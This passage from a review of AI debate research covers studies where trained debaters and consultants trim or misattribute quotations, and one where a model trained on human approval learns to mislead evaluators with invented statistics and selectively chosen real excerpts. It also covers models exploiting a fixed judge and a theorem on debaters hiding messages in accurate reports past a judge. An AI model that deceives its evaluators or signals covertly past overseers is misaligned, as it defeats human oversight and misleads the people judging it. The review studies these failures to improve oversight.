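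The other two cases involve honest debaters. One debater, arguing that a character called Johnny found an old woman amusing, twice quoted the same line about him laughing and placed it in a different scene each time.

The last question was about the most foolproof way for an American president to conduct an affair. The honest debater recommended using an aide's adjoining room and supported this with a verified phrase about the only strategy that "cuts out the Secret Service". But an excerpt it had quoted earlier described agents checking the woman before they let her into the aide's room, so the phrase probably described a different plan.

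The three transcripts show that debaters with the right answer also misused quotations. Both debaters earned their reward in the same way, so an honest debater had the same reason to stretch a quotation as a dishonest one. The transcripts cannot show how common such misuse was, or whether training increased it.

### Training by self-play

Arnesen and colleagues reported the first clear evidence that training debaters to win makes judges more accurate. They had Llama-3-8B, a small open model, hold two-turn debates in which both sides wrote each turn at the same time. The model first learned to imitate debates from the two earlier QuALITY studies, some by people and some by GPT-4-Turbo, and then practised against itself.

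The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on about 1,600 human verdicts from the same two studies. Without this training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time and gave poorly calibrated probabilities. The researchers wanted a judge that started from even odds, so that a consultant could not win just because the judge tended to agree.

During practice, the debater wrote two versions of its opening speech and two versions of its second speech for each opening, which made four complete debates. At the end of each debate, the judge gave its confidence in the debater's answer. An opening's score was the average confidence over the two debates that contained it.

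Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one opening leads to final confidences of 70% and 50%, and the other to 40% and 30%. Their scores are 0.60 and 0.35. The researchers turned the difference into a target for how strongly the model should prefer the first opening:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−7 × (0.60 − 0.35))) ≈ 0.85

The multiplier of 7 was chosen for debate. Training then adjusted the model towards this 85% preference. The method is a variant of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of outputs. The usual version uses only which output was better, while this one also used the size of the difference. Each of two training rounds added 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions. The debater's reward did not depend on which answer was correct.

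The trained debater beat its starting version 82.5% of the time. On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when copies of the trained model debated each other than when copies of the starting version did (p < 0.000001). Accuracy improved both on questions the starting model could answer itself and on those it got wrong.

Consultants trained in the same way also became more persuasive. The judge accepted their answers 36% of the time at the start and about half the time at the end, but its accuracy showed no clear change. This result is milder than the decline Khan and colleagues found, as expected when the judge accepted only half of the consultants' answers.

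### What training against an opponent adds

Most of debate's advantage in this study came from letting the judge see both cases, and little from the debaters' replies. In a further experiment to separate the effect of training from that of format, Arnesen and colleagues trained new debaters and consultants for a single turn. They then showed the judge two opposing speeches side by side, written either by two debaters or by two consultants. The speakers could not reply to each other in either case, so the formats were identical and only the training differed.

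The untrained versions did equally well. In the second half of training, judges were more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, although the difference from the final consultant was not statistically significant.

The judge in this experiment saw both debaters' speeches, though neither debater saw the other's. An empty claim looks worse beside a well-supported one, so debaters gain less from making empty claims. A consultant's judge has no opposing speech to compare. Arnesen and colleagues found some evidence that consultants had learned tricks that worked only on the judge used in training. They tested both kinds of speaker on GPT-4o, which had not been used in training. The correlation between success with the two judges was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants.

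### Twice as many quoted words

The trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the starting version's. The trained consultant used 70% fewer quotations, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

The fall among consultants is uncertain, because it varied so much that it was barely statistically significant and because the count may have missed some quotations. In one published transcript, the trained consultant stopped using the tags that mark a quotation for checking. It put lines from the story in ordinary quotation marks instead and numbered them "Quote 1" and "Quote 2". If the count relied on the tags, it missed these. Either way, the judge could no longer tell whether the quoted words were genuine.

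The increase among debaters has more than one component. Arnesen and colleagues published debates on two randomly chosen questions, each argued by the model before and after training. One question is how many times a Mrs. Perkins runs into an actress called Darling. The debater arguing for "twice" needed evidence of a meeting in the ship's lounge. Before training, it quoted a remark about making the best of things, which proved nothing. After training, it quoted the sentence in which Darling and a companion sit down across from Mrs. Perkins.

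The other question is whether a man wants to ask his girlfriend, Linda, to live with him for a while or to marry him forever. The excerpts point clearly to the temporary arrangement, which the story calls "Non-P". The debater arguing for that answer quoted only the last line of the man's rehearsed proposal before training, and most of the proposal afterward. In both debates, training led to fuller and more relevant quotations.

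The opposing debater's best evidence in the second case was the man's private admission that he loved Linda "in more than a Non-P way". The sentence begins by saying that he would not have admitted this even to her, which suggests that he did not plan to propose on that basis. Before training, the debater quoted the whole sentence. After training, it started the quotation at "much less to anyone else", leaving out that he would not have told Linda. Its opponent did not restore the missing words.

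This is a real example of a debater trained to win trimming a quotation. The model may have cut the sentence there by accident rather than as a learned tactic, and one example is not enough to establish a trend.

The same transcript shows why a count of quoted words is a poor measure of evidence:

- The debater arguing for marriage twice quoted a long passage about the man kicking a broken lift door, which has no bearing on what he meant to ask.
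- Its opponent said that one of its quotations was not in the story, although the label showed that it was, and then quoted the same sentence itself.
- One accepted quotation began with the last letter of "Linda", so the software in this study did let through part of a word.

Before training, the debaters often filled their speeches by repeating the same few sentences. After training, they replaced some of this repetition with quotations, which probably accounts for part of the 96%. A judge loses little when an irrelevant quotation replaces a repeated assertion.

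Trained consultants also misused genuine lines. In one story, a man called Skkiru, whose girlfriend has become a high priestess, accuses a rival of having "had your eye on her for some time". The consultant attributed this accusation first to the rival and then to the girlfriend. A careful judge could have noticed the mistake, but only because the same speech included a longer excerpt showing that Skkiru was the speaker.

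### A single model trained for approval

The most worrying evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which studied the standard method of training on human approval. The model, Llama-2-7B, read a QuALITY passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it with no opponent. Unlike a consultant, it could choose the correct answer.

The training reward came from a second model that imitated human judgments. Wen and colleagues tried two versions of this model, one trained on the verdicts that Khan and colleagues collected from people who had not read the stories, and one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different chatbots.

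Thirty-five people then evaluated answers the model gave before and after training. Unlike the judges in hidden-passage debates, they could see the passage, but they had only three minutes, which is too short for most people to read it all. In this respect they were closer to the judges in the 2022 studies, who could skim the story.

| Source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All verdicts that were mistaken, before → after |
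|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on QuALITY arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |

The figures for accepted wrong answers cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The model hardly became more accurate, yet evaluators approved its answers more often. With the first reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes in both conditions, so they do not seem to have been less careful with the trained model.

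Wen and colleagues compared the model's arguments from before and after training. The model had invented evidence before training, some of it nonsensical or irrelevant, but its later inventions were more convincing. In one case, the trained model defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics presented as quotations, and an evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics" showed the answer was correct. The model also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support wrong answers. Even evaluators who tried to check these against the text had trouble with them. After training, the model's arguments contradicted themselves less often, and their errors were harder to spot.

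An automatic quote check would have caught the invented statistics but passed the real fragments. Wen and colleagues do not report how many mistakes each kind of evidence caused, so it is unclear how much a check would have helped. A model trained with a check in place might also have learned to quote selectively instead of inventing evidence, because selective quotation would then be the safer way to win approval.

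Another model, trained with a reward for being correct, became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the reward for approval, not from training itself.

### How much the opponent explains

The self-play study provides some evidence that adding an opponent turns a harmful reward into a useful one, because its debaters and consultants shared a starting model, a training method and a judge. The contrast with Wen and colleagues is much weaker evidence. Their experiment used a different model and reward, the evaluators could see the text, and nobody had verified the quotations.

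Having an opponent is not a sufficient safeguard either, since the debaters at Anthropic had opponents and still learned to exploit a fixed judge's preference for a certain phrase. Arnesen and colleagues began with a judge trained on human verdicts, which may have made some of the easier tricks ineffective, but they warn that stronger models might still find strategies that confuse the judge. Their debaters had only two rounds of training and came from a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. The 2026 debates by Carro and colleagues used a far more capable debater but no hidden text, so they cannot show whether these patterns persist in stronger models.

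A stronger debater would search a story more thoroughly, which should help the honest side with its most common failure in 2024. It would also find more material that seems to support a wrong answer, and excerpt it more skilfully. Judge accuracy measures only the net effect, so it could rise while misleading quotation becomes more common, if honest debaters improve faster.

None of these studies measured trimming directly. They counted quotations, quoted words, repetitions and failed matches, which software can count without understanding the story. A debater who cuts six crucial words from one excerpt and adds an irrelevant paragraph elsewhere would be counted as quoting more. To measure trimming, someone who has read the story would have to compare each excerpt with the sentences around it and decide whether the missing words change its meaning. Doing this for honest and dishonest debaters,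 before and after training, would show whether the reward had encouraged trimming.

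## Whether rules about evidence can prevent misleading quotation (2023–2026)

The quote check does not cover words that a debater leaves out. A judge can ask for those words, an opponent can quote them, or software could display them. Courts and debating competitions have rules about such omissions, but the hidden-passage experiments relied mostly on the judge to ask questions and the opponent to watch for them.

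### What judges learned to ask for

During their 2023 study, Michael and colleagues held regular feedback sessions where participants reviewed cases that had gone wrong and discussed how to improve. Most of the advice they published concerns consultancy, where no opponent can correct a misleading excerpt. The advice is based on experience, and nobody measured whether any single tactic improved accuracy. Because participants took turns as judge and consultant, the advice also includes ways for consultants to get around some of the judges' questions.

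Participants concluded that asking a consultant for evidence in favour of the other answer might not counter selective quotation. A dishonest consultant can reply that the story contains none. They preferred to ask for evidence *against* the other answer, because a consultant who has just called that answer wrong can hardly claim that nothing in the story bears on it. However, the consultant still chooses what to quote and can pick another passage that misleads out of context.

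Judges could also describe a version of events in which the other answer is right and ask for a rebuttal. Participants found that consultants, honest or not, then searched harder for evidence against that version, which gave the judge more chances to catch a lie. A dishonest consultant's best defence was to look cooperative, especially once the judge grew suspicious, so judges were advised not to believe consultants just because they engaged with the questions.

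Asking a consultant to expand a quotation was more promising. A consultant can deny that the story contains contrary evidence, but cannot deny that a quoted sentence continues. A refusal to expand the quotation therefore gives the judge information, much as a missing certificate does in the economic models of withheld evidence.

In one consultancy, for example, the story was about doctors who alter people's bodies to suit other planets, and the question was what the main benefit of becoming such a "changeling" seems to be. The correct answer was efficient labour and a shorter prison sentence. The consultant argued for superhuman powers and quoted the phrase "advantages of changeling bodies were greater". When the judge asked for the surrounding text, the consultant first talked about other things, then quoted only the words before the phrase.

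The interface numbered each excerpt's position in the story, so the judge could see where the gaps were. The judge listed the missing ranges and asked the consultant to fill them in order of priority. The consultant quoted the beginning and end of the most important gap but skipped seven words in the middle. The judge insisted on the complete text, which showed that the missing words were "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". Over these exchanges, the judge's confidence in the wrong answer fell from 75% to 10%.

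Michael and colleagues call this outcome atypical. It took nine turns from the consultant, more than twice the average. A consultant can also use up the 500-character quotation allowance on the judge's less important requests and then claim to have no room for the rest. The tactic also depends on knowing where the excerpts come from, which the software used by Khan and colleagues did not show.

The advice also included requesting random passages from parts of the story that the consultant had not covered. The judge can take these passages more or less at face value because the consultant did not choose them. But in a story of 27,700 characters, a random block of 500 characters has less than a 1% chance of containing the whole of a particular 300-character passage. Random requests are useful when evidence is spread throughout the story, but nearly useless when the answer depends on one scene.

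In the consultancy about the spy Pashkov, the judge tried several tactics and still chose the wrong answer. When the judge asked for evidence supporting the other side, the consultant quoted part of a report about the arrest of two Cuban agents before running out of space. The consultant never quoted a line shortly afterwards, in which the Cubans say that a "fat little Russian" framed them. The judge then asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, which did not help. In the debate on the same question, the honest debater quoted the Cubans' line in the opening statement. The judge later asked for a longer excerpt, and the dishonest debater only partly granted the request.

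GPT-4 was easier to question. Participants advised judges to ask it to summarize the whole story or argue for the other answer, because its replies often showed that it was lying. This tactic relied on one 2023 model being bad at lying, and there is little reason to expect it to work on a current model.

Experiments that let judges ask questions have generally been discouraging. Khan and colleagues found that human judges of debates did no better when they could ask questions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* mentions preliminary experiments with the 2026 model Qwen3.5-122B in which questions between rounds also had no significant effect on accuracy, although the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Neither study trained its judges to ask for specific missing text, so such questions may help more than these averages suggest.

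### Rules in courts and debating competitions

American federal courts address misleading excerpts through Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the rule of completeness. When one party introduces part of a statement, the opposing party may require the introduction of any other part, or any other statement, that in fairness should be considered with it. Since December 2023, the rule has covered unrecorded oral statements as well as documents and recordings. The added material is admissible even over a hearsay objection, which would normally exclude many statements made outside court.

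The rule lets the opposing party insist on completing the quotation immediately. The committee that drafted it worried that a correction later in the trial might not repair the first impression. Debates often delay corrections. When both sides write at the same time, as in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, a debater must wait until the next round to restore words the opponent left out, and has no chance to do so if the judge stops after the opening statements.

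In a debate published by Michael and colleagues, about a story called *Stalemate in Space*, an opponent completed a quotation without any such rule. The question was whether an official called Perat had read a woman's true thoughts or whether she had fooled him. The dishonest debater quoted a sentence saying that he never took "his probe from her mind". The honest debater replied by quoting words that come almost immediately afterwards, "it was not too difficult to elude the probe".

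This reply used about a sixth of the honest debater's 250-character quotation allowance for the turn. The judge still chose the wrong answer because the honest debater also lied about another scene and lost credibility. Completing a quotation corrects that excerpt, but the judge may decide the debate on other grounds.

Debaters could exploit the space that such replies take up. A debater who trims five excerpts by 60 characters each leaves the opponent 300 characters to restore, which is more than a whole turn's allowance. A debating version of Rule 106 could count the missing words against the allowance of the side that left them out.

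Someone would have to decide which words must be included for fairness. A court can examine the whole document, but in a hidden-passage debate only the debaters have read the story. Michael and colleagues discuss a related problem in comparing debate with litigation. In inquisitorial legal systems, a neutral magistrate investigates and presents the evidence. They point out that an AI system could fill this role only if its developers had already given it an incentive to seek the truth, which is the problem debate is supposed to solve. However, a weaker but better-trusted model might be able to decide whether a cut changes the meaning of a sentence, since this is a smaller task than answering the question.

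Competitive debaters in the United States face stricter rules. They read prepared excerpts aloud, usually from a longer passage with the chosen words highlighted. The National Speech & Debate Association, a leading organisation for high-school debating, requires the unread words to remain in the text so that opponents and judges can inspect them. It bans adding or deleting words in a way that significantly changes the author's conclusion, using internal ellipses that were not in the original, and "clipping", which means claiming to have read more of an excerpt than one did. Debaters who commit these offences lose the round. Debaters also lose if they make a formal accusation that the judge rejects, which discourages frivolous complaints.

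The quote check enforces the ban on deleted words only within a single excerpt. In the 2023 debate about *The Avenger*, the dishonest debater joined several certified fragments and filled one gap with a word of their own, "would". The judge could see from the highlighting that this word was not certified, but could not see which word it replaced.

Automatic defeat suits competitions better than experiments with a known correct answer. If the honest debater breaks the rule, enforcing it produces a wrong verdict. For a similar reason, Michael and colleagues had dropped automatic punishment for lies. They threatened GPT-4 debaters with "immediate disqualification" for putting text that was not verbatim inside the quotation tags, but the prompt did not mention trimming. A developer who trains debaters could reduce the offender's reward and still let the judge decide the answer on its merits.

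### What automatic context would cost

Software could automatically attach the surrounding text to every excerpt. Eight excerpts of about 120 characters each would total about 960 characters, or 3.5% of a 27,700-character story. Judges in the 2023 human debates saw the same share on average. Adding 200 characters on each side of every excerpt would raise the total to about 4,160 characters, or about 15% of the story, if the additions do not overlap.

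The judge would have to read perhaps 750 words of the story instead of 170, a modest burden for a person and a trivial one for a model. The amount depends on the number of excerpts, not the length of the source, so in a document a hundred times as long, the same additions would raise the share the judge reads from about 0.035% to 0.15%. The larger problem for the experiment is that a judge who has seen 15% of a short story is less of a non-expert, so any improvement might come mostly from the extra reading rather than from better protection against trimming.

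Extending each excerpt to the nearest sentence boundaries would add less text. If sentences average 90 characters and excerpts begin and end midway through them, this adds about 90 characters per excerpt and brings the total to 6%. In the invented example from the first section, full sentences would reveal the trimmed remark about trusting Orlo. The wider window would also show the next sentence, in which the captain changes the lock. Neither method would help if the contrary evidence were in another chapter.

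The rules would also have to settle whose allowance, if anyone's, the context counts against. One 120-character excerpt with 200 characters of context on each side comes to 520 characters, more than twice what a human debater could quote in a turn. But if the context didn't count, debaters could easily abuse the rule. A debater could split the 250-character allowance into fifty five-character excerpts, and the context could then reveal about 20,000 characters, nearly three quarters of the story. A limit on the number of excerpts would prevent this.

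None of the QuALITY debate studies from 2022 to 2024 tested automatic context or a formal right to complete a quotation. The evidence on related rules and features is thin:

| Rule or feature | Evidence from QuALITY debates |
|---|---|
| Verified and unverified labels | Khan and colleagues changed model judges' verdicts by changing the labels |
| Questions from the judge | Khan and colleagues found no gain in debate |
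| Links from excerpts to the story | Parrish and colleagues provided them in 2022, but did not test excerpts without them |
| Excerpts in story order, with positions | Michael and colleagues provided them, without a comparison |
| Limit on quotation | Michael and colleagues chose it after pilots showed what debaters could use, without comparing accuracy |
| Automatic surrounding text | Untested |
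| Right to complete a quotation at the other side's expense | Untested |
| Automatic defeat for a misleading excerpt | Untested |

In a fairly simple test, researchers could add context to the excerpts in finished debates and show the original and expanded transcripts to different judges. A third version could add the same amount of text from random parts of the story, to separate the effect of context from the effect of reading more. Researchers would then need to run new debates to see how debaters adapt once they know that the judge will see the surrounding words.

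### Accurate reports can still carry a hidden message

Even a complete set of evidence rules would leave debaters some choice about which accurate things to tell the judge. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study what a debater could do with that choice. Their paper is theoretical and contains no hidden passage or quotations. In their example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe but also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage, and can choose evidence that does both. The judge reaches the correct verdict but also learns something about the cause of the damage, which nobody asked about.

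Their model uses an existing form of debate with cross-examination. Two debaters disagree about the answer of a computer program that is too long for the judge to run. Some of its steps are random, and some may consult a person's judgment. The debate goes as follows:

1. For each step, the first debater reports the probability that the step produces a 1 instead of a 0.
2. The two debaters jointly generate a random number, which determines the result of the step according to the reported probability.
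3. The second debater may challenge the report, which ends the debate.
4. After a challenge, the judge samples that one step repeatedly. If the report is off by at least 1/(4d), the first debater loses. Otherwise the first debater wins.
5. If nobody makes a challenge, the result of the last step is the verdict.

The number d is at least 150 and grows with the program's sensitivity to small errors. A sensitive program therefore requires more accurate reports.

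An honest debater estimates each probability by running the step many times and averaging the results. A scheming debater does the same, then shifts every probability it reports by a small amount Δ, up if some hidden fact unrelated to the verdict is true and down if it is false.

Holland and colleagues prove that if Δ is below 1/(16d), the debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the program's own chance of answering "yes". An honest opponent cannot successfully challenge shifts this small, but over T steps the transcript's information about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until it approaches all there is to learn about it. Larger shifts carry more information per step but eventually make the debater lose.

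With d at its minimum of 150, the largest permitted shift is 1/2400, or about 0.04 percentage points. At that size, Δ²T reaches 1 only after 5.76 million steps. The theorem therefore guarantees almost no disclosure in a short exchange. The proof does not cover sentences of ordinary language, which can convey far more than a tiny change in a probability.

The result also assumes an honest and careful cross-examiner, steps whose probabilities lie between 1% and 99%, and a judge who is initially uncertain enough about the hidden fact. It measures what an observer could in principle learn from the transcript, whether or not the judge notices. The hidden message is true in the strategy that Holland and colleagues analyse. They mention a version in which the debater tries to move the judge towards a chosen belief, but their theorems do not cover it. The proof therefore shows that checks on accuracy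 do not prevent unrequested communication, but not that the judge ends up with a false belief.

A simpler example in their appendix is closer to selective quotation. A program must find any marked item in a list. Three quarters of the marked items are in one half of the list, and a hidden fact determines which half. The program searches at random and always returns a correct item, but the half the item comes from hints at the hidden fact. If the program can also favour searching one half, it can use its choice among correct answers to send a message. A debater with several true excerpts that all support an answer has a similar choice.

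As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge a pattern of reports as well as a single one. The judge averages the errors over the last W steps, which tends to cancel random errors but not persistent shifts in one direction. In their analysis, an honest debater with a true claim wins at least 60% of the time under this rule, and a debater who shifts every report by 1/(d√W) or more wins less than 1% of the time. A larger window requires more work from the judge, and the window must exceed 256 steps before the new rule catches any shifts small enough to be safe under the old one. They present the rule as a limit on this strategy, not a guarantee that transcripts are free of hidden messages.

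The idea might transfer to quotations better than the theorem does. One badly cut excerpt could be an accident, as with the debater who left out the start of the sentence about Linda. But if a reader checked several hundred trimmed excerpts and found that the missing words nearly always hurt the debater's case, the cuts would be hard to explain as accidents. The reader would need access to the stories, but could do this audit after the debates without revealing any text to the judge.

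Holland and colleagues cite *Lying with Truths*, a 2026 paper by Hu and colleagues on groups of AI agents, as showing that language models can use evidence to manipulate beliefs without relying on directly false claims. This supports Holland and colleagues' general concern, but they do not test this claim themselves, and their theorems do not depend on it.

### Debates without certified quotations

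Recent experiments have mostly stopped using stories that the judge cannot read, in line with the objection that hiding a text is a narrow stand-in for a gap in ability between debaters and judge. They show how debate works with other models and questions, but they provide less evidence about quotation.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, from 2025, comes closest to the hidden-passage design. Human judges decided whether claims about COVID-19 were true after three rounds with GPT-4o, which served as both debater and consultant. The model had sources the judges could not see. The study included 121 claims, 448 debates, 448 consultancies and 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones.

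| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

The difference between debate and consultancy after the sessions was significant overall and for judges with mainstream views, but not for sceptics. When judges started out right and the consultant argued for the wrong answer, only 49.3% of them stayed right. However, the consultancies came first, and the researchers then chose 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debates therefore had more practised and perhaps more careful judges, which weakens the comparison.

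The study's "verified" evidence was much weaker than a verified quotation. The researchers told some of the model judges to count evidence as verified if the debater put it in special tags and added a web address. They told the corresponding debaters to write in their own words and highlight only a brief key point. They had also used GPT-4o to expand short search results into longer source texts, so even a perfect match with those texts would not have proved that the words were on the web page. And they deliberately included misinformation sources, which a debater could quote accurately in support of a false claim. The judge therefore also had to know whether to trust the source, which is unnecessary in a QuALITY debate because the story determines what is true.

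Models also judged the COVID-19 claims. GPT-4o judged correctly in 69.8% of debates as itself and in 78.5% when it imitated a person whose background and beliefs the debaters knew. Only models judged the additional 184 climate claims. Correct consultants helped those judges and incorrect ones hurt them badly, while debate gave steadier results. Because most of the climate claims were true, a judge who always answered "true" would have scored nearly 80%. The study gives some evidence that an opponent helps when judges cannot see the sources, but it cannot separate the effect of selective quotation from that of paraphrase, invention or bad sources.

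Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and gave each debater three turns of up to 100 words. The debates used neither a hidden text nor certified excerpts. The experiments produced 507 decisions by human judges, and each person judged one question.

Human judges' accuracy improved significantly after debate (p = 0.028), while accuracy after consultancy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group started about ten points lower than the consultancy group, below the level of guessing. The published percentages fit 53 of 92 people answering correctly after debate and 39 of 80 after consultancy, a difference that chance could easily produce. The improvement within the debate group is therefore better established than the advantage over consultancy. Combining several people's verdicts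 after a debate, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3%, but letting them discuss the question added nothing.

Results for model judges depended on the model. Without any assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading a debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not quite significant, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Their model judges probably knew many of the facts already, whereas judges of hidden stories start near chance and have more to gain. This explanation fits the earlier results, but the study provides no direct evidence on selective quotation, because a debater could choose facts selectively and a judge could reject them from memory without either looking at a source.

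*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* removed the difference in access by showing the judge the programming problem or logic puzzle along with the proposed solution. A critic said whether the solution was right. Compared with consultancy, adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A judge who can see the problem can check those claims directly, whereas a judge who cannot read the passage can check only what the debaters choose to quote.
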